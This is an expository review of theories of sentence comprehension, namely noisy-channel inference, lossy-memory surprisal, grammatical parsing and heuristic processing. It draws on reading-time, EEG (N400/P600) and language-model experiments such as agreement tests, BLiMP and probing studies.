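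To distinguish the two explanations, Levy and three colleagues replaced "at" with "toward", which doesn't resemble any other word that would fit. The sentence still contained "the player tossed a frisbee", so a purely local analysis should cause just as much difficulty. In 2009 they reported that readers had difficulty after "at" but not after "toward", as the noisy-channel model predicts. However, when Cutter, Filik and Paterson repeated the experiment in 2022 with 72 readers, their data favoured no difference between the two words. Levy's model remains a possible explanation of the slowdown, but the replication did not support its most specific prediction.

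Levy later combined the noisy-channel model with surprisal in *Integrating surprisal and uncertain-input models in online sentence comprehension*. In the combined model, a reader may adopt an analysis that contradicts the words on the page, then have difficulty when later words refute it.

### Imperfect memory

Errors can also arise inside the reader, who may have read a word correctly and then lost it. Futrell, Gibson and Levy built this into surprisal theory in 2020 with lossy-context surprisal. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) defines it by replacing the true context with a lossy, or incomplete, memory of it. Since the same context can leave different memories, the predicted difficulty is an average over them:

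difficulty(word) ∝ average over memories m of [ −log₂ P(word | m) ]

For illustration, suppose "remained" in "When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm" has a surprisal of 6 bits if the reader remembers the comma and 10 bits if not. If readers forget the comma one time in four, the average is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 bits. Forgetting makes an unambiguous sentence slightly harder, even though the reader's predictions are as good as the remaining evidence allows. In the extreme case where memory keeps only the last few words, the measure reduces to the surprisal from an n-gram model, a simple language model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words.

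This leaves open which words a reader will forget. In resource-rational models, people use a limited memory as well as they can, keeping the words that most help them predict what comes next. In Hahn and colleagues' 2022 version, GPT-2 supplied the predictions and a second neural network learned how likely the reader should be to retain each word. *Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) bases the choice on grammar instead, so the reader keeps words that still need a grammatical partner. This may be less precise than a trained network, because it ignores the properties of individual words, but it makes the steps of processing easier to state. People read more slowly when they had more of these unfinished relations to maintain, even after the analysis controlled for GPT-2's surprisal. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026)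 also measures the burden of holding expectations about future words, but assumes perfect memory for the context and leaves a lossy version to later work.

### From sentences to messages

A listener usually wants to know what the speaker meant, and the exact sentence matters only as a means to that. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, therefore restate the formula with a message m and an utterance u:

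P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

An utterance here can be a single word or a sound. Wu and Cai make both terms depend on the listener's beliefs about three properties of the speaker. *Identity* covers attributes such as age and dialect, which affect what the speaker is likely to mean and how they would say it. *Fidelity* is how reliably the speaker's words match their meaning. *Knowledge* is how well informed the speaker seems, which determines how closely the listener expects them to keep to typical messages.

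Lower fidelity makes an utterance weaker evidence for its literal message. In Wu and Cai's illustration, an utterance favours the literal message over a nearby alternative by about 70 to 1 when fidelity is high and about 4 to 1 when it is low. If the listener thought the alternative 20 times as likely beforehand (an invented figure), the literal message would still end up more likely at high fidelity, but the alternative would be more likely at low fidelity.

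Experiments with foreign accents show a shift in this direction. Gibson and other colleagues had the same people record absurd sentences with and without an accent, and listeners corrected the accented versions more often. The effect was about 20% for sentences like the one about the candle and about 15% for sentences like the one about tax law. It was not significant for active and passive sentences, which need two corrections.

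Wu and Cai's model also predicts that the effect of fidelity should depend on the word. British speakers use "bonnet" for the cover of a car engine, and Americans use it for a hat. Listeners take the speaker's accent into account when interpreting the word, but they should do so less if the speaker seems unreliable, because the choice of word is then less informative. "Foundation" can mean make-up or the base of a building in any dialect, so fidelity should not change how much listeners use the speaker's voice to choose between those meanings. The model also predicts that corrections of the candle sentence should increase as fidelity falls, which is the only one of these three predictions that the accent experiments support.

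### Priors and error models chosen to fit

Critics object that Bayes' rule can accommodate almost any answer if theorists are free to choose the prior and the noise model. The history of the noise model partly supports this objection. In 2013, Gibson and colleagues allowed only for dropped and added words. In 2016, Poppels and Levy tested "The package fell from the floor to the table". Repairing this sentence by dropping and adding words takes four changes, so readers should almost always have taken it literally, but they often did not. According to Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, Poppels and Levy concluded that readers also consider exchanges, in which two words swap places.

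But a reader who allows for exchanges should also correct "The ball kicked the girl", which people seldom do. The revised model therefore needed a restriction, perhaps that words are rarely exchanged across a main verb. In a Mandarin passive, both nouns come before the verb, separated by the marker *bei*, whereas in an active sentence the verb comes between them. Zhan and colleagues found that readers corrected implausible passives more often than implausible actives, which supports the restriction.

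An experiment in German gave a different result. In *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025), 48 people read sentences such as "Den Gärtner hat der Salat gegossen" ("The lettuce watered the gardener"). *Der* marks the subject and *den* the object, so exchanging the two articles makes the sentence sensible and also turns a rare word order into the usual one. Accuracy on such sentences was about 26 percentage points below the 99.2% for sensible sentences in the usual order. Whether a main verb stood between the nouns made no clear difference. Readers seldom misinterpreted implausible sentences that already had the usual order, though exchanging the nouns would have repaired them just as well. Bader and Meng concluded that readers consider exchanging function words of the same kind, such as two articles, but not nouns.

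Implausible German passives also produced few errors, although their first noun is the one acted on. This is evidence against a rule that the first noun always names the agent, because such a rule should have caused errors in both constructions. However, people often did exchange the nouns when Bader and Meng asked them to correct the sentences. Bader and Meng suggest that people assign implausible sentences a different prior in the two tasks. This may be true, but critics worry about this kind of adjustment.

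Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, similarly proves that for any pattern of reading times, there is a language model whose surprisals match it, apart from a constant for each context. The model gives each possible next word a probability that falls exponentially with its reading time, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two decades researchers avoided this problem by assuming that the right model was the one that predicted text best, but that assumption failed once better predictors of text began to match human reading less well. Cotterell concludes that theorists must derive the model from facts about the reader, such as memory limits, established independently of the reading times the model is meant to explain.

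Defenders of the noisy-channel account can meet this demand by measuring errors separately. *Verb omission errors*, by Bergen, Levy and Gibson, paired a reading experiment with a sentence-production experiment, so that the errors people make could inform predictions about the errors readers allow for. Researchers can also control the errors a reader sees. Wu and Cai describe a 2018 experiment by Ryskin and colleagues in which people retyped sentences and corrected any wording the speaker seemed not to have intended. People who had seen phrases with exchanged words, such as "in the time of nick", were more likely to change "the oven cleaned the grandmother" to "the grandmother cleaned the oven" than people who had seen a mixture of errors. Priors can be estimated independently too. Bader and Meng took the frequency of each German word order from a collection of texts and checked the probabilities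 of their sentences with a language model. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) similarly combines language models with human data to explain why people accept some incoherent comparisons more readily than others.

### Inference takes effort

An ideal reasoner weighs every candidate, however long it takes. Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, objects that this ideal ignores limits on time and motivation. Correcting an error takes work beyond ordinary comprehension, whereas good-enough processing saves work by skipping steps. Both can produce the same sensible reading of the candle sentence, so a question about who received what cannot distinguish them.

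Paape therefore asked participants to judge whether they understood a sentence and whether it was correct. Someone who consciously repaired the candle sentence should say that they understood it but that it is incorrect. Someone who skimmed it should say that they understood it and that it is correct. A statistical model of the answers and response times indicated that the same person has competing tendencies to repair the sentence, to skim it, and to stick to the grammar and reject it. The method cannot identify every inference because, as Levy noted, people sometimes correct a misprint without noticing it. Such a reader would give the same answers as one who skimmed.

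Bounded versions of the theory add the missing limits. In resource-rational accounts of memory, the reader makes the best use of a fixed capacity, though researchers still have to establish how large it is. Other versions limit the number of interpretations a reader considers. Hoover examines algorithms that draw interpretations at random, favoring probable ones, and keep those that fit the new word. In the simplest version, the reader guesses until an interpretation fits, which takes an average of 100 guesses for a word with a probability of 1 in 100 and 1,000 for a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The number of guesses therefore grows much faster than surprisal, which rises only from about 6.6 to 10 bits. Hoover notes that no known algorithm takes time in direct proportion to surprisal, so a theory of how readers carry out the inference may have to predict different reading times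 from the ideal theory.

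## The case for structured grammatical analysis

On a third view, people understand a sentence by working out how its words group into phrases and how those phrases fit inside one another, and misinterpretations are exceptions. In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the main noun of the subject "the key to the cabinets" is "key", so the verb is the singular "is", even though the plural "cabinets" comes right before it.

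The classic evidence that people have knowledge of grammar apart from meaning and familiarity is a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky published in 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense, and probably nobody had said it before, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order.

People sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Supporters of structured grammatical analysis regard this as a slip by a speaker who knows the agreement rule. They similarly explain misunderstood passives as slips that listeners make when answering questions about them. This explanation fits Bader and Meng's results on plausibility judgements.

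### One analysis or several

Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner set out the best-known version of this theory in a 1982 study of eye movements. In their account, the reader builds one analysis at a time and chooses it by two principles. Minimal attachment favours the structure with the fewest parts, so in "The girl found the lamb remained calm", the reader first takes "the lamb" as the object of "found" instead of starting a new clause. Late closure attaches new words to the phrase in progress, so in "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", the reader first puts "the lamb" in the "when" clause. Both principles spare the reader effort, but in these sentences they produce an analysis that fails at "remained".

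The reader then has to repair the analysis. Frazier and Rayner considered three ways to do this: starting again from the beginning, working backwards word by word, or going straight to where the reader made the wrong choice. They argued that readers' eyes often went straight to the ambiguous words, which suggests that readers use the failure to work out what went wrong. Psycholinguists call this selective reanalysis, and Yoshida and colleagues describe it as the traditional explanation of garden-path difficulty.

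Other theorists propose that readers keep several analyses in parallel, and in Hale's model they keep every analysis the grammar allows. Hale also assumed strong competence, meaning that readers apply the rules of the grammar directly. That assumption would be false if processing took effort unrelated to the grammar. In 1996 Daniel Jurafsky proposed that readers keep parallel analyses but drop any that become much less probable than the best one. On his account, a severe garden path is a sentence whose correct analysis readers have already dropped.

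These theories disagree about where the difficulty comes from. If readers keep a single analysis, those who happen to choose correctly have no extra difficulty at "remained", while those who choose wrongly have to repair their analysis. If readers keep all the analyses, they all have some difficulty, and how much depends on the probabilities. But in both theories, readers use a grammatical structure to arrive at an interpretation.

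### Agreement across intervening nouns

A language model doesn't have to output a grammatical structure, so researchers look for behaviour that would be hard to produce without one. Subject-verb agreement was the first major test. The model reads "The key to the cabinets" and assigns probabilities to "is" and "are". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will wrongly assign a higher probability to "are". Psycholinguists call a misleading noun like "cabinets" an attractor.

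In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg ran this test on LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and update an internal memory. Networks trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural did very well, but those trained only to predict the next word did worse as the number of attractors grew. With four attractors, their accuracy fell below chance, as *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) recounts. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the attractors must have been leading the networks to choose the wrong verb form. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training on word prediction was not enough to learn agreement.

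Gulordava and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They too trained LSTMs only to predict words, then tested them on sentence openings from Wikipedia. According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), the models were highly accurate in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and also on other kinds of agreement, such as between adjectives and nouns.

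A model could also score well on real sentences by using meaning instead of grammar. In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), Linzen gives the example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", followed by "barks" or "bark". Neighbourhoods and parks do not bark, so a model could choose "bark" without using grammar. Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type, producing openings such as "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "economy", would choose "barks", and meaning is no help because neither ideas nor economies bark. The networks did worse on these sentences, but much better than they would have if they had relied on meaning or on familiar strings of words.

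The attractors were essential to this result. Chomsky's own example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is much easier, because adjective-adjective-noun-verb-adverb is an ordinary sequence in English and its reverse is not. In 2000 Fernando Pereira showed that a model based only on pairs of neighbouring word classes gives the sentence a far higher probability than its scrambled versions. Even with attractors, a model could pass many items by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence.

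### Keeping track of unfinished structure

In 2019, Richard Futrell and colleagues tested whether language models keep track of what is still needed to complete a sentence, which they called its syntactic state. For example, "As the doctor studied the book" is a subordinate clause, so a main clause has to follow. All four models they tested showed some sensitivity to such requirements, including one that builds an explicit grammatical analysis. Only the two trained on large amounts of text responded to subtler cues in individual words.

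Wilcox and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2. Each item in their subordination test has four versions:

| | Second clause follows | Sentence stops |
|---|---|---|
| With "as" | As the doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office. | *As the doctor studied the book. |
| Without "as" | *The doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office. | The doctor studied the book. |

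The asterisks mark ungrammatical sentences. If GPT-2 has learned that a clause opening with "as" needs a second clause, "as" should make the full stop more surprising and the second clause less surprising. The first prediction held for 95.7% of items and the second for all of them. Neighbouring words cannot explain the result at the full stop, because the five words before it are the same in both versions. GPT-2 had to carry information forward from "as". It could have done so without representing the sentence's hierarchical structure, by remembering the "as" and having learned that sentences starting with it usually continue with a comma and more text.

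A test of centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, is harder to pass with shallow heuristics. Wilcox and colleagues compared "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated" with a version ending in "deteriorated painted". The first version is correct because the inner clause has to finish before the outer one, so "painted" goes with "artist" and "deteriorated" with "painting". A model that matched the first of these verbs to the first noun would rate the wrong version as more likely. Knowing that "painted" often follows "artist" doesn't help either, because "who lived long ago" separates them. GPT-2 assigned lower surprisal to the correct order in 85.7% of items.

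GPT-2 did not handle rarer constructions the way people do. One example is "I know what you burned after reading yesterday", where "what" is the object of both "burned" and "reading".

### SyntaxGym and BLiMP

SyntaxGym, a website launched in 2020 where researchers share sets of test sentences, made these experiments easier to repeat and compare. A typical set has 20 to 40 items, each in four versions, and specifies in advance which version should be more surprising at which word. A model that assigned probabilities at random would satisfy each prediction about half the time.

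BLiMP is broader but less precise. It contains 67,000 template-generated minimal pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", that cover 12 areas of English grammar. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Newer models have not pulled far ahead on these comparisons. Across BLiMP and similar English collections, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, both chose correctly about 80% of the time, according to *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 with between 1 and 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their BLiMP scores ranged from 75% to 80%, using the average log probability per token. The averages conceal large differences between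 areas of grammar:

| Area of grammar | Example, with the ungrammatical form in brackets | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The cats licked themselves (itself). | 98–99% |
| Subject-verb agreement | These dogs like (likes) to jump. | 79–88% |
| Words such as "ever" | Nobody (Everybody) has ever left. | 67–72% |
| Limits on forming questions | Whose hat should Ann wear? (Whose should Ann wear hat?) | 64–72% |

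These models are small by current standards, and the leading commercial systems may do better. But saying that a model "knows English grammar" is too broad a conclusion for the models that researchers can examine in this way.

### Does a low probability mean bad grammar?

All these tests treat a difference in probability as evidence about grammar. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that other things also make sentences improbable. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each (here, "cold water") in four ways.

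| Change | Ending | Expected rise in surprisal | Result in eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less frequent phrase | cold beer | Smallest | No significant rise |
| Odd in practice | cold tears | Small | As large as for "water cold" in seven models, larger in one |
| Odd in meaning | cold laptops | Medium | Larger than for "water cold" in all eight |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | Largest | Smaller than for "cold laptops" |

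The expected order depends on probability being a good indicator of grammaticality. The models, which included Gemma, Qwen and OLMo systems with up to 32 billion parameters, did not produce this order. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual minimal-pair experiment to judging food by people's faces. If too much salt were the only possible fault, a grimace would always indicate it, but diners also grimace at too much oregano.

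Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. It contains only one kind of grammatical error, and putting the adjective after the noun is correct in Spanish and other languages the models have seen.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues offer a more basic reply in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They treat a sentence as the result of two steps, in which a speaker first chooses a message and then expresses it, occasionally making an error. With some simplifying assumptions, this gives

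surprisal of a grammatical sentence ≈ surprisal of its message

surprisal of an ungrammatical sentence ≈ surprisal of its message + cost of the error

A grammatical error adds a lot of surprisal when errors are rare and when the speaker could have made many different ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message about cold water has a surprisal of 30 bits, the message about cold laptops has 45, and an error adds 12. "Water cold" then has a surprisal of 42 bits and "cold laptops" has 45, so the ungrammatical sentence is more probable. Leivada and colleagues found this pattern, and it arises here even though the model penalises every grammatical error. When two sentences share a message, as "cold water" and "water cold" do, subtracting one surprisal from the other cancels the 30 bits for the message and leaves the 12 for the error.

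Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the difference between them tended to be larger when people rated the sentences further apart. The account also predicts that probability will be poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they aren't paired. The standard measure of this separation, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neither GPT-2 nor Llama 3 70B exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency.

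In a revised version of their paper, Leivada and colleagues reply that minimal pairs link surprisal to grammar only because the experimenter has excluded every other fault. That is true, but excluding other faults is how a controlled experiment works. Both sides now accept that a low probability alone is not enough to infer a grammatical error. A difference within a matched pair is still evidence that the model has learned something about form, though how much depends on the pair. A model could prefer "cold water" to "water cold" just by knowing that adjectives come before nouns, whereas the sentence about the painting requires far more knowledge.

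### Grammaticality inside the network

People can judge a single sentence without comparing it with another. Researchers test whether a model contains the information needed for this by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal states.

Wang and colleagues trained their probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, together with damaged copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled a few words. When they applied it to BLiMP sentences one at a time, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for probability. The probe did worse than probability on pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A probe that merely recovered probability from the internal states should not have done better on grammar and worse on plausibility.

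Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested more directly whether 25 models separate grammaticality from probability. They averaged the internal states for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe. To check that the probe wasn't detecting probability instead, they built some probes from improbable grammatical sentences and highly probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected probability should have failed after this change, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. It fell by about one point when the test sentences were implausible. The signal appeared at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical and not at the word before, so the models detect the error as they process the sentence.

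The signal is not strong, though. In the five best models, the probes that worked on English averaged about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal also depends on model size. Probes built from examples in the linguistics literature succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 sets in the smallest model and on 94% in Qwen3-14B.

### From grammar to interpretation

A model that can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones may still not work out how the words of a sentence fit together. Li and Kim note that nobody has linked the signal they found to a representation of phrase structure. Other probes do recover sentence structure, by predicting which word each word depends on. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) applied three of these probes to 32 open models and found that a probe's accuracy did not predict the model's BLiMP score, either overall or in particular areas of grammar.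 Information that researchers can extract from a network may therefore play little part in what the network does.

The gap is wider for questions about meaning. BERT did well on agreement tests but still labeled "The lawyer saw the doctor" as following from "The doctor saw the lawyer". In "The postmen were bitten by the dog", a model needs to identify "postmen" as the subject to choose "were" over "was". Identifying the subject doesn't settle who did the biting, because the subject of a passive verb is the one acted on. A model could get every verb right and still answer that the postmen bit the dog. To find out whether a model uses grammar when it answers, researchers have to ask it who did what, or alter its internal representation of the structure and see whether the answer changes. With a garden-path sentence, for example, they can alter the features that correspond to competing parses.

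## The case that heuristics approximate rational inference

Good-enough processing and noisy-channel inference predict many of the same mistakes, and some theorists think they describe a single process. On this view, readers always try to infer what the writer meant, but they have too little time and memory to use all the evidence. A quick rule such as "the first noun is the one who acts" is then rational inference from part of the evidence. Much of the support for this view comes from brain responses to sentences that reverse who would normally do what to whom.

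### Reversed roles without an N400

Kuperberg (2016), in *Separate streams or probabilistic inference?*, describes a surprising finding that she and her colleagues made in 2003. The word "eat" produced as small an N400 in "Every morning at breakfast the eggs would eat" as in "Every morning at breakfast the boys would eat". The N400 is a brain response that is usually large after a word that does not fit the meaning, so the absurd sentence should have produced a larger one. The responses to the two sentences differed only later, in the P600.

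One explanation was that the N400 reflects mere association, since "eat" goes with "breakfast" and "eggs" whatever the grammar. An experiment that Chow and colleagues published in 2016 showed that this was too simple. They compared two pairs of sentences, each made from a single set of words:

| Sentence | N400 at the last word |
|---|---|
| The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served. | Small |
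| The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served. | Equally small, followed by a larger P600 |
| The exterminator inquired which neighbour the landlord had evicted. | Small |
| The neighbour inquired which exterminator the landlord had evicted. | Larger |

In the second pair, readers must have used some grammar to work out which two people the eviction involved. In the first pair, they apparently did not use grammar to work out who served whom, at least not in time to affect the N400. People can do this with more time. When they completed the sentence themselves, about a quarter supplied "served" after "which customer the waitress had", and nobody did after "which waitress the customer had".

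### Two streams or one

Many theories explain this with separate processing streams. In Kim and Osterhout's version, a semantic stream combines the words into a plausible event while a syntactic stream analyses the grammar. For "The hearty meal was devouring", the semantic stream finds an event in which someone devours the meal, so there is no N400. The syntactic stream then detects the wrong verb form, which produces a P600. "The dusty tabletops were devouring" suggests no plausible event, so it produces an N400 and no P600.

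Li and Ettinger (2023), in *Heuristic interpretation as rational inference*, describe two kinds of result that are hard to explain with such theories. First, some sentences produce both an N400 and a P600. "The tenant inquired which exterminator the landlord had evicted" produces both when compared with the version about a neighbour, but the semantic stream should either find a plausible event or fail to, which should produce only one of these responses. Second, the same change can have opposite effects. Ehrenhofer and colleagues reversed the roles in sentences built like Chow's, such as "which cowboy the bull had ridden", and found an N400 but no P600. A theory that predicts the response from the type of change cannot explain both experiments.

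Kuperberg also objects that researchers keep discovering new kinds of information that affect reading, and if each needs its own stream, the theory merely redescribes the data. Her other objection is that the streams' timing is inconsistent. Chow and colleagues need a fast mechanism that relates the participants by meaning and a slower one that assigns their roles, but researchers studying garden-path sentences in the 1980s had proposed a similar meaning-based mechanism and concluded that it was slow.

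Kuperberg's alternative is a single process that infers the event that best explains the words so far and predicts what will come next. It gives more weight to combinations of cues that have been reliable in the past. "Waitress" followed by "customer", in a sentence about a restaurant, is good evidence that the waitress served the customer. The full phrase "which waitress the customer had" is rarer and is not reliable evidence for any other event. A reader with limited time therefore expects "served", so the word produces a small N400. Once the reader reaches "served", the evidence as a whole favours the customer as the one serving. Kuperberg links the P600 to this large change of belief and to the reader's adjustment to an experiment full of odd sentences.

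This account needs no separate heuristic, because a reader who relies on the most reliable cues will sometimes ignore the grammar. But testing it requires a way to measure reliability. Kuperberg suggests measuring how much a reader's earlier inferences from the same cues varied, and acknowledges that this has not yet been done. Until then, a theorist could explain any missing N400 by calling the relevant cues reliable.

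The account also implies that readers should be uncertain when cues conflict. But the Sentence Gestalt model, a small neural network that psychologists built to simulate comprehension, assigns the eggs the role of the thing eaten with high confidence. *Ensemble Kalman filter for uncertainty in human language comprehension* (Bhandari, Lopopolo and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a Bayesian final layer, which made its uncertainty somewhat more like people's.

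### A heuristic that weighs errors

Li and Ettinger made the idea precise enough to run on the original sentences from nine experiments. Their model considers two interpretations of each sentence. One is literal, and the other is an alternative that Li and Ettinger wrote by hand, usually the smallest change that would make an odd sentence plausible. The model then applies the noisy-channel formula and selects the interpretation *m* of the received sentence *s* with the higher value of

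P(m) × P(s | m)

The prior P(m) comes from GPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018. It is the probability of the whole sentence, adjusted for length. The second term falls with the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other:

P(s | m) ∝ 1 − (cost of the changes) / (length of the longer sentence in characters)

The literal interpretation needs no changes, so its value is 1. Suppose that exchanging "waitress" and "customer" gives a value of 0.8. The model will then correct the sentence only if the alternative's prior is more than 1.25 times the literal one's, so it may correct some reversed sentences but not others.

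The selected interpretation determines both brain responses:

N400 = −P(last word | selected context)

P600 = 1 − similarity(selected interpretation, literal interpretation)

The minus sign makes the N400 larger when the word is less probable. For the P600, a second neural network converts each interpretation into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, where 1 means identical. If the model corrects the waitress sentence, "served" fits well and the N400 is small, but the corrected and literal interpretations conflict, which produces a P600. If it keeps the literal interpretation, there is no conflict and only the N400 grows.

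| Odd sentence | Response in people | Response in the model |
|---|---|---|
| ...which waitress the customer had served | P600 | P600 |
| ...which cowboy the bull had ridden | N400 | N400 |
| The hearty meal was devouring... | P600 | P600 |
| The dusty tabletops were devouring... | N400 | Both |
| The journalist astonished the article. | Both | Both |
| The tenant inquired which exterminator the landlord had evicted. (two experiments) | Both | Both |
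| The neighbour inquired which exterminator the landlord had evicted. | N400 | N400 |
| Kim recommended Shakespeare everyone... | P600 | P600 |

The model matched eight of the nine experiments, including those that produced both an N400 and a P600. In the first of the two exterminator experiments, it corrected about three-quarters of the odd sentences, and these corrections produced the P600. "Evicted" was so improbable in the remaining quarter that the average N400 rose as well. The two role-reversal experiments had different results because GPT gave the normal order a much higher probability in sentences like the one about the waitress, but not in those like the one about the cowboy.

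That success may be partly due to a weakness in GPT. People rated the reversed sentences in the cowboy experiment at 40 out of 100 for plausibility and the normal ones at 88, yet GPT often gave the reversed version the higher prior. The model also "corrected" more than half of the sensible sentences in the journalist experiment, turning "The journalist wrote the article" into "The journalist was written by the article".

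The one failure has a similar cause. GPT assigned a higher probability to "The dusty tabletops were devoured" than to "The dusty tabletops were devouring", probably because inanimate nouns are seldom the subjects of active verbs. The model therefore made a correction that people apparently do not make, and predicted a P600 that they do not show. GPT-2, GPT-3 and two other language models had the same bias. Another limitation is that real readers can consider far more than two interpretations, and no experimenter selects the alternative for them.

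### Accuracy against depth

Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, go further and place shallow and rational reading on one scale. They use the formula for shallow reading given earlier, but add the context *c* and replace λ₀ · t with a single number, λ, for the depth of processing:

p(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) × e^(−λ · d(w, x))

As before, p₀ stands for the reader's expectations and d for the departure from the word on the page. A larger λ gives d more weight. If d is the negative logarithm of the probability of the error, then noisy-channel inference is the case λ = 1, which gives exactly Bayes' rule.

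In the earlier candle example, the sensible message was 1,000 times as likely as the absurd one. If writers drop "to" once in 10,000 times, Bayes' rule favours the literal reading by 10 to 1. At λ = ½, the formula uses the square root of the error's probability, which is 1 in 100, and favours the sensible reading by 10 to 1. A shallow reader and a fully rational one can therefore have the same beliefs about writers and still interpret the sentence differently.

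Li and Futrell measure depth as the number of bits of information the reader has extracted from the word, that is, how far the reader's beliefs have moved from p₀. For any given depth, their formula yields the smallest average departure from the input. A shallow reader makes more errors than a deep one, but the heuristic is a rational choice in the sense that no reader could do better with the same number of bits.

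Reaching the literal interpretation takes as many bits as the word's surprisal. Li and Futrell divide this total into the part needed for the shallow interpretation and the rest:

surprisal = shallow surprisal + deep surprisal

They propose that the N400 is proportional to the shallow part and the P600 to the deep part, which reflects the discrepancy between the shallow and literal interpretations. Suppose that after "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing", a reader gives "anecdote" a probability of 1/8 and each of the other words below 1/1,024:

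| Last word | Shallow interpretation | Surprisal | Shallow part (N400) | Deep part (P600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anecdote | "anecdote" | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| hearse | "hearse" | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| anecdotes | "anecdote" | 10 bits | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| antidote | "anecdote" or "antidote", equally likely | 10 bits | 5.5 bits | 4.5 bits |

The numbers are invented, but their pattern matches the brain responses Gibson described for these sentences, where both responses to "antidote" were also smaller.

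Li and Futrell use the version of the formula that includes time to show how one process can look like two stages. When the word is "antidote", depth increases quickly as the reader settles on "anecdote", then more slowly, then quickly again at about 5 bits, when "antidote" overtakes "anecdote". A reader who moves on to the next word while depth is increasing slowly will keep the mistaken interpretation. When Li and Futrell applied this rule to garden-path sentences, it correctly ranked the three types by how much they slow reading, which GPT-2's surprisal did not.

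They tested the division of surprisal on individual trials from three experiments. The shallow part predicted the N400 in all three, and the deep part predicted the P600 in two. Undivided surprisal did not predict the P600 in any of them. They also improved on Li and Ettinger's model by using a language model, GPT-3, to generate the alternative interpretations.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Li and Futrell set λ separately for most experiments, at values from 0.6 to 2, by checking which simulated pattern looked right. Factors such as the task could well change how deeply people read, but the model does not predict a result if λ was chosen to fit it. The model also did poorly on the role-reversed sentences that began the debate. It produced an N400 that people do not show, because GPT-2 assigned those sentences a higher probability than people do.

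### Language models as measuring instruments

In both theories, language models estimate how much a reader expects a word or sentence, and the theorists' formulas model the inference about what the writer meant. A good fit is therefore evidence about people, but it does not show that GPT or GPT-2 makes this inference.

Language models' probability estimates can still distort tests of the theory. *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (2025) compared surprisal with brain responses from three German experiments and found that it matched neither the N400 nor the P600 consistently. Simple word associations affected the models' surprisal, particularly in smaller models. Li and Futrell divide surprisal into two parts and would not expect the total to match either response. However, they calculate both parts from the same kind of probabilities, so any distortion would carry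 over.

Some researchers directly test the unified view on language models. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rely more on plausibility when a second task competes for their resources.

### Do readers notice the error?

Paape argues that skimming and inference are separate processes. His evidence comes from the two-part judgement described earlier, in which "get it, correct" points to skimming and "get it, incorrect" to inference.

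His 355 participants read six kinds of sentence whose faults people often miss. Besides the candle sentences, these included "More engineers relocated to San Francisco than our accountant did" and "No test is too difficult to fail". "Too difficult to fail" makes no sense, because a difficult test is easy to fail, but the full sentence seems to say that no test is so hard that one must fail it.

Paape analysed the answers with a race model. Three processes start together when the sentence appears, and the first to finish determines the answer:

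response time = shortest of (skimming time, inference time, rejection time) + a constant

Rejection here means answering "don't get it". Each process's time varies randomly from trial to trial around an average that depends on the sentence and the reader. If a participant answers "get it, incorrect" after eight seconds, inference finished then and the other two processes would have taken longer. The times can therefore help show whether inference finishes first more often on candle sentences because it is faster or only because skimming is slower. Paape found that, compared with correct sentences, the candle sentences slowed skimming and sped up both inference and rejection.

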